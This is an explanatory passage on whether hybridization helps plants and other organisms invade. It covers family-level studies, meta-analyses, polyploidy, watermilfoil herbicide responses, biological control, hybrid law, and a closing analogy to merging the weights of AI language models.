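The number of "other hybrids" is the hardest to estimate. Hovick and Whitney point out that hybridization is so common that some invaders would be hybrids even if crossing had no effect on invasiveness. Broad surveys such as *Patterns of Hybridization in Plants*, which covers 282 families, help show how common hybridization is, but they miss many hybrids that failed.

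### Do families that hybridize more invade more?

Comparing plant families avoids choosing cases by their outcome. If crossing promotes invasion, families whose species cross readily should contain a larger share of invasive species. Whitney, Ahern and Campbell tested this in 2009 and found that families prone to hybridization did not have more invasive species.

Such a test has to account for shared descent, because related families inherit many of the same traits and so are not independent evidence. In the invented example below, A and B are each other's closest relatives, and so are C and D.

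| Family | Hybrids per 100 species | Invaders per 100 species |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 |
| B | 16 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

Among four families, A has more hybrids than its close relative B but fewer invaders, and C has more hybrids than its close relative D but fewer invaders. Families with more hybrids still have more invaders overall, but only because one pair has more of both than the other. That difference could go back to a single ancestor that happened to be weedy and to cross easily. The four families therefore provide three independent comparisons, one for the hypothesis and two against it. This method is called independent contrasts. In practice, researchers also scale each difference by the time since the two branches separated, because distant relatives have had longer to diverge by chance.

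A comparison of plant families can easily miss a real effect of hybridization. In a hypothetical family of 2,000 species, 40 are invasive, four of them because of hybridization. Without it, the family would have 36 invasive species, or 1.8 percent instead of 2. Differences between families in climate, trade and growth form would obscure a gap that small. Some families contribute far more than their share of the world's naturalised plants, which are plants that reproduce in the wild outside their native range (Lenzner 2021).

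Plant families also differ in ways that affect both crossing and invasion. Ellstrand, Whitkus and Rieseberg (1996) found in *Distribution of spontaneous plant hybrids* that hybrids were concentrated in certain families, mostly among perennials that rely on pollen from other plants. If annuals tend to invade more than perennials do, families with many hybrids could have few invaders even if crossing helps plants invade.

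A newer analysis that includes several of these traits reaches the opposite result. Schmidt, Davies and Farrell (2021), in *Opposing macroevolutionary and trait‐mediated patterns of threat and naturalisation in flowering plants*, compared families that together contain about 300,000 flowering plant species, of which 12,256 have become naturalised somewhere (figures from the 2020 preprint). They found a higher share of naturalised species in families with more recorded hybrids, and in those that include annuals, occupy more climate zones or can make seed without sex.

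Schmidt and colleagues corrected for shared descent by splitting the unexplained differences between families into two parts. One part is similar in closely related families, as it would be if a trait had drifted at random along the branches of the evolutionary tree. The other part is specific to each family. The first part accounted for about 93 percent of the unexplained variation in naturalisation, so an analysis that treated the families as independent could have produced badly wrong results.

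The two studies may not conflict, because they measured different outcomes. A naturalised plant sustains itself in the wild but may never spread far. When Schmidt and colleagues switched to the 4,540 species that one compendium lists as invasive, the model fitted noticeably worse. They attributed this to the smaller number of species and perhaps to inconsistent use of the word "invasive". Hybridization might help a species establish itself without making it spread aggressively.

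The association with naturalisation may also arise without any benefit from crossing. A species with a wide native range meets more relatives to cross with, and people are more likely to carry it abroad. Families with many hybrids also had fewer threatened species, as would be expected if both results reflect how widespread a family's species are. Uneven study effort could also produce the association, since botanists record more hybrids in well-studied floras and may also notice more of the native plants that turn up elsewhere. The team allowed for this in its analysis of threatened species but not in its analysis of naturalised species.

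The model adjusts for each family's age and for how fast it has produced new species. Weil, Habrant and colleagues (2025), in *Can macroevolution inform contemporary invasion potential?*, caution that researchers rarely test the assumptions linking ancient evolutionary history to present invasions. Even if those assumptions hold, a family's record of hybridization is at best indirect evidence of what happened in any one invader.

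### Pooling the experiments

Hovick and Whitney compared hybrids directly with their parents. They read 1,538 abstracts and found 72 hybrids that researchers had linked to invasion, weediness or an expanding range. Of these, 59 were plants, eight were fungi or water moulds and five were animals. The evidence for most was weak. For 34 of the 59 plants, researchers had confirmed the hybrid ancestry and suggested that it caused the spread, but Hovick and Whitney found no data to judge that suggestion.

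The comparison covered only experiments that raised hybrids and parents in a common environment and included the more invasive parent. This ruled out a study of cordgrass in San Francisco Bay, which found that geese preferred the native *S. foliosa* to the hybrid. The study left out the more invasive parent, *S. alterniflora*, which geese may like as little as the hybrid, so it can't show that crossing helped the hybrid.

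Suitable experiments existed for 18 hybrids, and the two researchers could combine the results for 15 of them. These were 11 plants, two animals and two pathogens, covered by 34 studies. For each comparison, the researchers calculated an effect size, which is the difference between the hybrid's average and the better parent's, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among individuals). If hybrids average 120 seeds, the better parent averages 100 and the standard deviation is 40, the effect size is 0.5. The version they used, Hedges' *d*, also includes a small correction for small samples. They combined repeated studies of a hybrid into one value so that a much-studied plant would not dominate the average.

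They separated wild hybrids from resynthesised ones. In the table, P is the probability of an average difference at least as large as the one observed if the true average difference were zero.

| Trait | Wild hybrids | Resynthesised F1 | Resynthesised later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fecundity | higher (6 hybrids, P = 0.005) | no clear difference (4, P = 0.47) | no clear difference (4, P = 0.47) |
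| Survival | no clear difference (4, P = 0.72) | no clear difference (3, P = 0.45) | no clear difference (4, P = 0.90) |
| Size | larger (9, P = 0.046) | no clear difference (2, P = 0.33) | no clear difference (4, P = 0.44) |

The fecundity result is the strongest. All six wild hybrids had higher fecundity than their more invasive parent, though individually the advantage was statistically clear only in California's wild radish and Oxford ragwort. For the two pathogens, the ability to cause disease was used as a proxy for fecundity. If the Texas sunflower, also one of the six, turns out not to be a hybrid, five cases remain.

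The size result is much less certain. Even if hybrids matched their parents in everything, nine independent tests would produce at least one P value below 0.05 about 37 percent of the time. Two plants with very large hybrids, cattails (*Typha*) and a watermilfoil (*Myriophyllum*), also strongly influenced the average.

The average difference in survival between hybrids and parents is near zero because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Hybrids of lettuce, radish, groundsel and a small freshwater fish survived significantly better than the parent they were tested against, while knotweed and tiger salamander hybrids survived significantly worse. Tiger salamander hybrid larvae survived well in wild ponds in California, but the survival experiments used newly made crosses and compared them with the introduced parent.

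Hybrids that spread clonally were larger than their parents on average, as expected if cloning preserves heterosis. Other hybrids were not, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. The clearest size advantages were in cattails, watermilfoil and knotweed, whose invasive hybrid populations consist largely of F1 plants that multiply by cloning. Hybrid ice plants (*Carpobrotus*) and San Francisco's hybrid cordgrass also grow clonally but often reproduce sexually, and they were not larger than their more invasive parents.

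Size and fecundity are indirect measures of invasiveness. They seem reasonable, since *Invasiveness of plants is predicted by size and fecundity* compared five pairs of related species in their native range and found that the invasive species were larger and more fecund than their non-invasive relatives. But extra seeds add little to a population if seedlings have few places to grow. Population growth is a better measure, though only four of the pooled studies estimated it, in lettuce and radish. In lettuce, differences in population growth depended on survival, not seed number.

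### Selection after the cross, or survivors only

Wild hybrids had an advantage over their parents in two traits, while newly made hybrids had no consistent advantage. This is possibly because selection had already removed many of the poor gene combinations from the wild populations.

If so, resynthesised hybrids should improve over time. Hovick and Whitney could test this for fecundity in sunflowers, lettuce and radishes. Overall, hybrids gained about 0.11 of a standard deviation per generation relative to their better parent, though this was not quite significant (P = 0.067). The trend was upwards in sunflowers and radishes, and a curve fitted to these two suggested that hybrids overtook their parents by about the fifth generation. Some of the sunflower data came from Hovick and Whitney's unpublished experiments.

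In one experiment, F1 hybrids between crop lettuce and its wild relative survived better than the wild plants, but the advantage had disappeared by the third generation. This looks like ordinary heterosis fading before selection had time to act.

Hybrid survival, measured in sunflowers, lettuce and tiger salamanders, fell with each generation relative to the parent (P = 0.011). Hovick and Whitney suggest a trade-off, at least in sunflowers, where hybrids came to make more seed but survived less well. For an annual plant, this can still be a net gain. If each adult hybrid initially makes 100 seeds and half of seedlings survive to flower, the average is 50 seeds per seedling. If later hybrids make 150 seeds and 40 percent of seedlings survive, the average rises to 60.

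Wild hybrids could also look better without any improvement within populations, because we only see the ones that survived. Suppose hybrids from different crosses are on average 0.5 standard deviations worse than their better parent, and crosses vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the same units. About 16 crosses in 100 would then beat the better parent by chance, by an average of 0.26 units. If the other 84 died out, every hybrid that researchers collected in the wild would outperform its better parent, even though most crosses had failed and no population had improved since it formed.

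Researchers' choices add to this effect. Hovick and Whitney started from hybrids already linked to invasion and left out those that exist only in experiments, so their result describes successful hybrids and can't be applied to a new cross. They found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, but tests for this are weak with so few species. They also excluded crosses within a species, so they would not have counted the western corn rootworm, in which *No Clear Effect of Admixture between Two European Invading Outbreaks* found little benefit. That study stresses the field's need for negative results.

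The contrast between wild and resynthesised hybrids is uncertain. One group differed significantly from its parents and the other did not, but a direct test found no significant difference between the groups for any of the three traits (P = 0.19 for fecundity). That test could easily miss a real difference, because each group had only a handful of species and the species differed widely, and a less cautious method did find a difference.

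Still, the long sunflower experiment independently supports selection after the cross, because hybrids improved over the generations and controls did not. The loss of failed crosses can't explain that trend, since the experiment followed its populations from the start. Both processes probably contribute, and under either one a cross supplies variation that usually needs sorting before it produces a strong invader. Hybrids that clone themselves are the exceptions, since one good F1 plant may be enough.

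### Extra chromosomes

Many hybrid invaders are also polyploid, so it is hard to know whether hybridization or the extra chromosomes helped them. Of Hovick and Whitney's 59 plants, 37 (63 percent) are polyploid, but only 16 (about 27 percent) have more chromosome sets than their parents, as *Spartina anglica* and the goatsbeards do. The other 21 come from parents that were apparently already polyploid.

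Polyploidy may help a plant invade even if it has no hybrid ancestry. On this point, Hovick and Whitney cite a 2012 review by te Beest and colleagues and a 2011 study by Pandit and colleagues that compared chromosome numbers. The study found that invasive plants tend to be polyploid, while endangered plants tend to have only two sets of chromosomes.

That association does not require crossing between species, because chromosomes can also double within a single species. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Genome-wide analysis tracks the emergence of intraspecific polyploids in Phragmites australis*, trace such polyploids in the common reed. A comparison based only on chromosome counts would group these plants with *S. anglica*. The counts can also be hard to interpret. For example, there is a dispute over whether *S. anglica* has eight, twelve or sixteen sets of chromosomes.

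The timing of the doubling also matters. If a species was polyploid long before people moved it, its extra chromosomes may be one reason it succeeded, but no new lineage had to arise after its arrival. In Ellstrand and Schierenbeck's terms, such an invader was "born", whereas English cordgrass was "made". Both kinds would strengthen a statistical link between polyploidy and invasion, so we can't tell from the link alone how often doubling after arrival starts an invasion.

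Polyploidy may also explain part of the family-level result. Schmidt and colleagues describe it as typical of naturalised plants, based on earlier theory and comparisons, but they did not include it in their model. If families with many hybrids also have many polyploids, some of the apparent effect of hybridization could be due to chromosome number.

Even good experiments may not show whether a hybrid does better than both its parents or inherited its vigour from one of them. A form of spotted knapweed with four sets of chromosomes is invasive in North America and seems to descend from a cross. Researchers have grown it in careful common garden experiments, but they can't tell which explanation is right because one of its parents is unknown.

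Where the parents are known, Hovick and Whitney recommend making three kinds of plant from the same stock: hybrids without doubling, hybrids with doubling, and doubled plants of a single species. Researchers would then grow all of them beside the original parents. Invented seed counts show how the comparison works:

| Seeds per plant | Pure species | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Not doubled | 100 | 5 |
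| Doubled | 90 | 130 |

Genome doubling reduces the pure species' seed production by 10 seeds but increases the hybrid's by 125. Neither crossing nor doubling raises seed production alone, but together they raise it above the parent's. Much of the gain would come from restored fertility, so growth and survival need separate measurements. The greenhouse comparison of sterile and fertile cordgrass from a German salt marsh included only hybrids. To complete the design, researchers would need to grow doubled plants of *S. maritima* and *S. alterniflora* beside ordinary ones.

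## Control programmes and law: when the target is a hybrid

The comparisons across many species describe hybrids on average, but a control programme has to deal with a particular hybrid, often using methods developed for one of its parents. Agencies set herbicide doses by testing one species, import insects that feed on one host, and enforce laws that list species by name. A hybrid may respond differently to the herbicide or the insect, and the law may not cover it. Field staff may not know that a plant is a hybrid, so crews in San Francisco Bay send some cordgrass plants for genetic testing.

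### Eurasian watermilfoil and 2,4-D

Eurasian watermilfoil (*Myriophyllum spicatum*) reached the United States in the 1940s. *A KASP Genotyping Method to Identify Northern Watermilfoil, Eurasian Watermilfoil, and Their* describes how this underwater plant forms dense mats and how its fragile stems break off, float away and take root elsewhere. It crosses with the native northern watermilfoil (*M. sibiricum*). Lake managers often treat Eurasian watermilfoil with 2,4-D, a herbicide that mimics a plant growth hormone. When some treatments worked less well than expected, managers suspected hybrids.

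In *Hybrid watermilfoil lineages are more invasive and less sensitive to a commonly used herbicide*, LaRue, Zuellig and colleagues (2012) compared 12 hybrid and 13 Eurasian populations from lakes in Michigan and Wisconsin. The hybrids fell into at least five genetic groups, which probably came from separate crosses. The researchers grew the plants in tanks for two to three months, then cut 12-centimetre tips and kept them for two days in clean water or in the herbicide 2,4-D at 100 to 500 micrograms per litre. They then planted the tips and measured their growth about three weeks later.

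The hybrids grew longer than Eurasian watermilfoil with or without herbicide. That alone would leave more hybrid material after a treatment, even if the herbicide harmed both plants equally. Invented figures show why growth and sensitivity need separate measurements:

| Plant | Growth without herbicide | Growth after herbicide | Share of growth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasian | 10 cm | 4 cm | 40% |
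| Faster-growing hybrid | 20 cm | 8 cm | 40% |
| Less sensitive hybrid | 10 cm | 8 cm | 80% |

LaRue and her co-authors found both differences. Hybrids also kept a larger share of their growth at every dose except the lowest, and this was true across hybrid populations with separate origins.

In these experiments, all the plants given a particular dose shared one tub, so an unnoticed difference between tubs could have affected the results. The doses were below the usual target of 1,000 to 2,000 micrograms per litre, and a preliminary test above 2,000 killed both kinds of plant. The researchers point out that 2,4-D dilutes quickly in a lake, so many plants receive less than the target dose. The results therefore apply best to weak treatments and to plants at the edges of treated areas.

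The experiments also did not include northern watermilfoil, so they can't show that the hybrid outgrows both parents. In later surveys of eight Minnesota lakes that did include it, hybrid beds produced more flowers and covered more of the surface than beds of either parent, though stem counts did not differ significantly.

If hybrids are less sensitive, repeated treatment could make them more common, as spraying did with resistant weedy rice. Even partial protection would be enough. If each treatment kills 90 percent of the Eurasian plants but only 70 percent of the hybrids, and both regrow equally well, hybrids go from 10 percent of the plants in a lake to 75 percent after three treatments.

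LaRue and colleagues looked for this pattern in 16 lakes in the Menominee River watershed, on the Michigan–Wisconsin border. Hybrids were more common in the eight lakes that managers had treated with 2,4-D at least twice in ten years than in the eight untreated ones. But managers may have treated those lakes because hybrids were already causing trouble there, or boats may have brought more hybrids to busy lakes. Without older records of which plants grew where, we can't tell which explanation is right.

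### Differences between clones

In a later greenhouse experiment, Hannah Hoff and colleagues at Montana State University grew four clones each of hybrid and Eurasian watermilfoil. The hybrids grew faster on average, but 2,4-D reduced growth by a similar proportion in both. The fastest Eurasian clone grew about as well as the fastest hybrid, and a survey of Minnesota lakes had found that clone in 93 percent of the pure Eurasian infestations. According to Cambridge University Press' *Research Sheds Light on Watermilfoil Management*, Hoff recommends that managers prioritize fast-growing clones, whether or not they are hybrids.

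Hoff's team tested far fewer clones than LaRue's, so it could have missed less sensitive hybrids. Two even earlier studies compared one Eurasian clone with one hybrid clone and found no difference in growth or herbicide response. As with knotweed, results from so few clones depend heavily on which ones the researchers choose.

There is clear evidence that particular clones resist another herbicide, fluridone. Michigan limits its use to 6 micrograms per litre. *Confusion and ambiguity concerning the terms resistance and tolerance in aquatic plant* explains that this dose came from early studies, which concluded that it should normally kill Eurasian watermilfoil. But fluridone failed to control a hybrid clone, MG-237, in Townline Lake, and a genetic survey later found the same clone in at least seven other Michigan lakes.

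The clone could have become resistant before it spread, or a mutation could have made it resistant in Townline Lake alone. Chorak and Thum (2020), in *Identification of resistant clones of Eurasian (Myriophyllum spicatum) and hybrid*, grew MG-237 from five lakes at the Michigan dose for about 50 days. Growth did not fall significantly in any of the samples, which suggests that the clone became resistant before it spread. A second clone was also resistant, but the other six, which included both hybrid and Eurasian plants, grew significantly less. The Townline samples included one from 2017, when MG-237 had recolonised the lake after several years of treatment with other herbicides.

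Chorak and Thum propose a catalogue of common clones and their responses to each herbicide. A manager could then identify the clones in a lake and choose a herbicide accordingly, even if nobody knew which gene made a clone resistant. A test that only distinguishes hybrids from their parents would not be enough. The catalogue would need regular updates because clones acquire new mutations and hybrid watermilfoil reproduces by seed.

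### Insects and fungi that prefer one host

Biological control uses an invader's natural enemies against it. Before a release, researchers test whether the insect or fungus would attack crops and native plants, so they favour agents with very few hosts. But an agent specific enough to be safe may also do poorly on some forms of the weed. In 1971 Australia released a rust fungus against skeletonweed, a relative of the dandelion. It controlled the common narrow-leaved form so well that two other, resistant forms spread into its place. This shows how narrowly a fungus can be matched to its host, although the three forms were not newly formed hybrids.

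A hybrid may lack a chemical that an insect uses to recognise its host, or it may have weaker defences than either parent, so each pairing of insect and hybrid has to be tested. The milfoil weevil, a North American insect that originally fed on northern watermilfoil, does better on Eurasian watermilfoil. Sarah Roley and Raymond Newman found in 2006 that its performance on the hybrid of the two was broadly intermediate.

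To control knotweed, researchers chose a sap-sucking insect from Japan, the psyllid *Aphalara itadori*. Fritzi Grevstad and colleagues reported in 2013 that psyllids from Kyushu, in the south, did better on Japanese knotweed and the Bohemian hybrid, while those from Hokkaido, in the north, did better on giant knotweed. A programme that released only the Hokkaido insects would have been a poor match for the hybrid.

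Ana Camargo and colleagues found in 2022 that a third population, from Murakami on the island of Honshu, performed best on the hybrid, Bohemian knotweed. The experiment near Bern showed the hybrid's vigour against competitors, but that vigour evidently doesn't protect it from every enemy. Good performance in a laboratory may not lead to control outdoors, though. Britain began releasing the Kyushu psyllids in 2010, mainly against Japanese knotweed, and they survived some winters without building up large populations. Hybridization can't explain that failure, since the target was a parent species.

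Several species of tamarisk, or saltcedar, reached North America in the nineteenth century. *Will climate change increase hybridization risk between potential plant invaders and their congeners in Europe?* (Klonner, Dullinger and colleagues, 2017) describes the hybrid of *Tamarix ramosissima* and *T. chinensis* as by far the most successful and widespread of them. In 2001, before anyone knew how common the hybrid was, US researchers began releasing Asian leaf beetles of the genus *Diorhabda* in the open to control tamarisk. John Gaskin and Barbara Schaal identified the hybrid from DNA the following year.

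The beetles do feed on hybrids and have stripped the leaves from tamarisk along many western rivers. In 2014 Wyatt Williams and colleagues compared plants with different mixtures of the two parents. Those with more *T. ramosissima* ancestry were easier for the beetles to attack, but they put more resources into their roots and recovered better after losing their leaves. Such plants therefore seem more vulnerable when judged by damage than by regrowth, and a single defoliation may look like a success where the shrubs will survive it.

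The mixture changes with latitude, so managers could in principle predict where tamarisk will recover best. But latitude also affects the beetles directly. The first beetles released came from northern Asia and used day length to time their winter dormancy. In the southern United States they stopped feeding too early in the summer, which could be mistaken for resistance in the local hybrids. Genetic work by Amanda Stahlke and colleagues has since shown that some of the introduced beetle species are hybridizing too.

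### Hybrids in the law

Invasive species laws are meant to remove or exclude a lineage, and endangered species laws to protect one. A hybrid between a native and an invader can fall under either kind of law or neither. Theodoropoulos and colleagues note that such hybrids have no clear legal status, although there are strict rules designed to keep the genes of genetically modified organisms out of wild populations.

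In the United States, the Endangered Species Act of 1973 contains no general rule for hybrids. The Fish and Wildlife Service at first held that they were not protected. This affected the dusky seaside sparrow, a Florida bird with only males left by 1980. Biologists wanted to cross the males with females of another subspecies and backcross the offspring, but the service declined to support the plan, partly because the offspring would not have counted as dusky seaside sparrows. The last pure male died in 1987. The service withdrew its hybrid policy in 1990 and proposed a more flexible one in 1996, but never finalized it. Theodoropoulos and his co-authors describe the US position as still in limbo.

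The agency therefore decides case by case. When it considered protecting westslope cutthroat trout in 2003, it counted some populations with up to 20 percent foreign ancestry as westslope cutthroat if the fish still looked native. It then decided not to list the trout. A lower limit would have left fewer qualifying populations and made the trout look rarer. A limit of zero could leave most of the remaining native genes unprotected, so it is not obviously safer.

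Britain's Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981 made it an offence to plant Japanese knotweed in the wild. The Act's list of banned plants for England and Wales did not include giant knotweed or its hybrid with Japanese knotweed until 2010, so for almost 30 years anyone who planted the hybrid could argue that the ban did not cover it. The list also includes *Rhododendron ponticum* and its cross with *R. maximum*, but has no separate entry for the cross between *R. ponticum* and *R. catawbiense*, the species that Milne and Abbott linked with cold tolerance.

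The European Union's 2014 regulation on invasive species defines alien species more broadly, to include hybrids that might survive and reproduce. But its restrictions on keeping, selling and releasing apply only to a list of named species, and the definition doesn't specify how much ancestry from a listed species a hybrid needs to be covered. For knotweed, the EU settled the question in 2025 by listing both parent species and the Bohemian hybrid separately.

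Even a clear rule can be hard to apply in the field. Wolves in Europe cross with domestic dogs, and a hunter could shoot a wolf and claim to have mistaken it for a hybrid. In 2014 the standing committee of the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty, recommended that governments protect free-living wolf–dog hybrids from the public while letting official teams remove them. The hybrids are protected only for the sake of wolves, which people might otherwise shoot by mistake or on the pretext that they were hybrids.

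To measure policymakers' attention to the subject, Theodoropoulos and colleagues searched Overton, a database of more than 18 million policy documents, in January 2025. They found 188 documents that contained both "genetic pollution" and a word beginning with "hybrid", an average of about nine a year since 1999. The number is low partly because of the search terms. "Genetic pollution" is the reviewers' preferred term for the spread of introduced genes into native populations, and the search would have missed documents that used only "introgression" or "genetic swamping". Overton also covers every area of policy, so most of its documents would not be expected to cover hybrids.

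The review includes a decision tree for people who draft laws or plan conservation work. It distinguishes a quick genetic screen, for instance of mitochondrial DNA, from a more detailed one that estimates each individual's ancestry from many markers in the cell nucleus. Mitochondrial DNA alone can mislead, because the offspring of a native mother and an introduced father would pass as native. The review also warns against automatically removing hybrids where most of the remaining natives carry some introduced genes. Its first recommendation is to avoid introducing related species.

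### Predicting the next crosses

Europe's gardens hold more than 16,000 ornamental plant species, many from other continents. As the climate warms, some might escape and cross with wild relatives. Klonner and colleagues estimated how often the suitable habitats of garden plants and their relatives would overlap. They began with 783 garden plants that had naturalised elsewhere but not in Europe, and kept those that had relatives growing wild in Europe and belonged to groups with a record of both hybridization and invasion. This left 34 garden plants and 173 relatives, 133 of them native and 40 already naturalised.

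The team used records of where each plant grows to model the temperatures and rainfall it tolerates, then mapped the areas that suit it now and those that would suit it in 2050–2100 under mild, medium and severe warming. On average, the projected area suitable for the garden plants grew, while that for their relatives stayed the same or shrank. The area that suited both did not change significantly. A second measure of overlap fell because it also counts areas that suit only one of the two plants. For example, if a garden plant's suitable area grows from 100 map squares to 150 and it still shares 50 of them with a relative, the shared part drops from half to a third.

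Individual pairs differ widely from the average. Overlap increased markedly for some goldenrods, ashes, honeysuckles and cherries, and goldenrods have already produced invasive hybrids in Europe. The models also treat every pair alike, although some cross easily and others hardly at all. Suppose 20 pairs start with the same overlap. If 19 of them can't cross and their overlap halves, while the other crosses readily and its overlap doubles, average overlap falls by more than 40 percent but the chance of a new hybrid roughly doubles. A useful forecast would weight each pair by how readily it crosses and how likely the offspring are to spread, but Klonner and his co-authors had no reliable data for either.

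The maps also leave out crosses among plants that already grow wild in Europe, such as the knotweeds. A garden plant can cross without escaping first. Gardeners grow many species where the plants could not sustain a wild population, and relatives such as common groundsel and petty spurge grow as weeds in the same flower beds.

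## Merging AI models: experiments on combining trained weights

A study that mapped possible new garden hybrids in Europe lacked data on which plants would cross. Combining two trained models takes little computing, so AI developers can try a cross and then give the parent models and the merged model the same tests.

A language model is a large network of simple units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects others, and training adjusts them. A developer first trains a base model on a huge amount of general text. Others may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on something narrower, such as mathematics or Japanese. If the base model is open-weight, anyone can do this and publish the result. Model merging combines the weights of two or more such models into one, with little or no further training.

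### Adding what each model learned

An early method, the "model soup", averaged the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) worked instead with the changes that fine-tuning makes. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

A merge is then the base plus a weighted sum of task vectors, where each λ sets how much of a parent's change to include:

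θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Here is an example with only three weights:

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Both task vectors added in full | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Task vectors averaged | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If A's speciality depends on the first weight and B's on the second, adding the vectors keeps both. The changes to the third weight cancel, which does harm only if one of the models depended on its change. Averaging also halves the useful changes, and with eight specialists that changed different weights, each change would shrink to an eighth. Adding all the changes in full can instead move the weights so far from the base that the network stops working well, so the choice of λ matters a great deal.

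The full sum resembles transgressive segregation, because one descendant combines useful changes that were split between the parents. But in a real model, the effect of each weight depends on many others, so a merge can fail even where the numbers add up.

### Why the parents usually need a common ancestor

The units in a network have no natural order. Suppose two small networks each have one unit that responds to French and one that responds to numbers, but in opposite positions. Averaging the networks position by position gives two units that each respond weakly to both. Models fine-tuned from the same base avoid this problem because their units start in the same positions and mostly stay there. This need for units to line up is a bit like chromosome pairing in a hybrid.

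*MERGE³* (2025) states that models can be merged only if they all descend from the same base model. Its experiments used 27 models derived from Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) says that most methods also assume the same architecture and arrangement of weights, and often the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces.

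Researchers are now trying to relax these conditions. *Transport and Merge* (2026) runs a small set of inputs through two models with different architectures, finds which parts respond alike, and uses those matches to combine their weights. It reports consistent improvements in smaller models for particular languages and subjects. *NinaXander* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and connects blocks from two different kinds of model, converting the signals that pass between them, so it resembles hybridization less than combining weights does.

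Models with a common ancestor don't always merge successfully either. In the experiments reported in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, lineages lost the ability to merge when they had learned conflicting conventions, but not when only their weights had drifted apart. The paper compares this to the Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibilities that make some hybrids sterile, though its experiments did not show such isolation arising by itself. In every repeat of a six-generation experiment, merging a model with its stored ancestor gave better results than merging it with a contemporary.

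### Methods for conflicting changes

Several methods are designed to keep the parents' changes from cancelling each other out. The best known, TIES (2023), first discards each model's smallest changes. For each weight, it then determines whether the remaining changes are mostly positive or mostly negative, and averages only the changes with that sign. If three models changed a weight by +3, +1 and −2, a plain average would be +0.67, while TIES would drop the −2 and get +2. A related method, DARE, randomly drops part of each task vector and scales up the rest to compensate.

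Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested how well such methods work on models that nobody had designed to be merged. For each of four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, they took 12 public fine-tuned versions, merged randomly chosen sets of 2 to 12, and scored the results on 16 standard tests. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points. TSV-Merge and Iso-C are newer methods that break the changes in each layer into separate directions and rebalance them.

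| Method | 2 models merged | 12 models merged |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six methods in the study, was the only one that reliably gave noticeable gains. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned models beat their base, so the gains didn't come just from strong parent models. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the base, which may explain their losses. They had also been developed for specialist models with clearly separate roles. When Hitit and colleagues merged only mathematics and medical models, the merges lost hardly any performance.

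### Breeding merges by test score

Developers can use evolutionary merging to search for good values of λ instead of choosing each one by hand. A program builds many merges with different settings, tests them, and uses the best ones to choose the next batch. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used this method to combine a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models. All three models descended from Mistral-7B.

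The researchers searched through 1,000 settings using 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese, then tested the best merge on 250 other problems. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| First mathematics parent | 18.4% |
| Second mathematics parent | 30.0% |
| Merge with standard TIES settings | 4.4% |
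| Merge with standard TIES and DARE settings | 35.2% |
| Best result from fine-tuning one parent on the same 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Merge with evolved TIES and DARE settings | 52.0% |
| Evolved merge combined with layers from the Japanese parent | 55.2% |

The evolved merge had an advantage over its parents because the search had selected it on problems similar to those in the test, but a parent fine-tuned on the same problems still did worse. The choice of parents also mattered, since adding eight irrelevant models to the pool in a separate experiment reduced the score from 50.0 to 40.8 percent.

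Later work has made the search less computationally demanding and more varied. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) provides software for evolutionary merging on modest hardware. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimization, a statistical search method, can produce competitive merges with far fewer tests. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses merging as one step in a longer evolutionary process, making each child by mixing its parents' task vectors in random proportions.

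*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), also from Sakana AI, borrows more from biology. The program picks a random split point in the list of weights. The offspring model takes more from one parent before that point and more from the other after it, somewhat as chromosomes exchange segments. Successful offspring join the breeding pool, so later generations can inherit weights in more complicated patterns.

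The program also makes models compete for a limited reward on each training question. If 15 models answer a question correctly, each gets a fifteenth of a point, while the only model to answer another question correctly gets a full point. This keeps unusual specialists in the pool. Finally, the program favours a second parent that does well where the first does badly. Abrantes and colleagues call this attraction and consider it crucial, but in their language-model experiment the average score was 63.5 with it and 63.0 without. With only three runs of each, that difference could easily be chance.

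Varied parents can give a merged model more abilities to inherit. Suppose each of three parents has 30 percent of some set of rare abilities. If they acquired these independently, about 66 percent of the abilities (1 − 0.7³) are present in at least one parent. If all three have the same ones, only 30 percent are. Even a perfect merge can't inherit an ability that no parent had, although it may combine inherited abilities in new ways.

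### Do the offspring beat the best parent?

The Japanese mathematics merge clearly beat all its parents on the test, but the test required both solving problems and answering in Japanese, and each parent was weak in at least one of these skills. Suppose one parent always answers in Japanese but solves 10 percent of the problems, while another solves 80 percent but answers in Japanese only 20 percent of the time. If the two skills are independent, the parents score 10 and 16 percent. An offspring halfway between them in both skills answers in Japanese 60 percent of the time and solves 45 percent of the problems, so it scores 27 percent. It beats both parents even though it is worse than the better parent at each skill. Heterosis can arise in the same way, as in the earlier example of fruits and seeds.

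Abrantes and colleagues tested two skills separately, by merging a mathematics model with one trained to act as an agent on tasks such as web shopping:

| Model | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Agent parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Merged model | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

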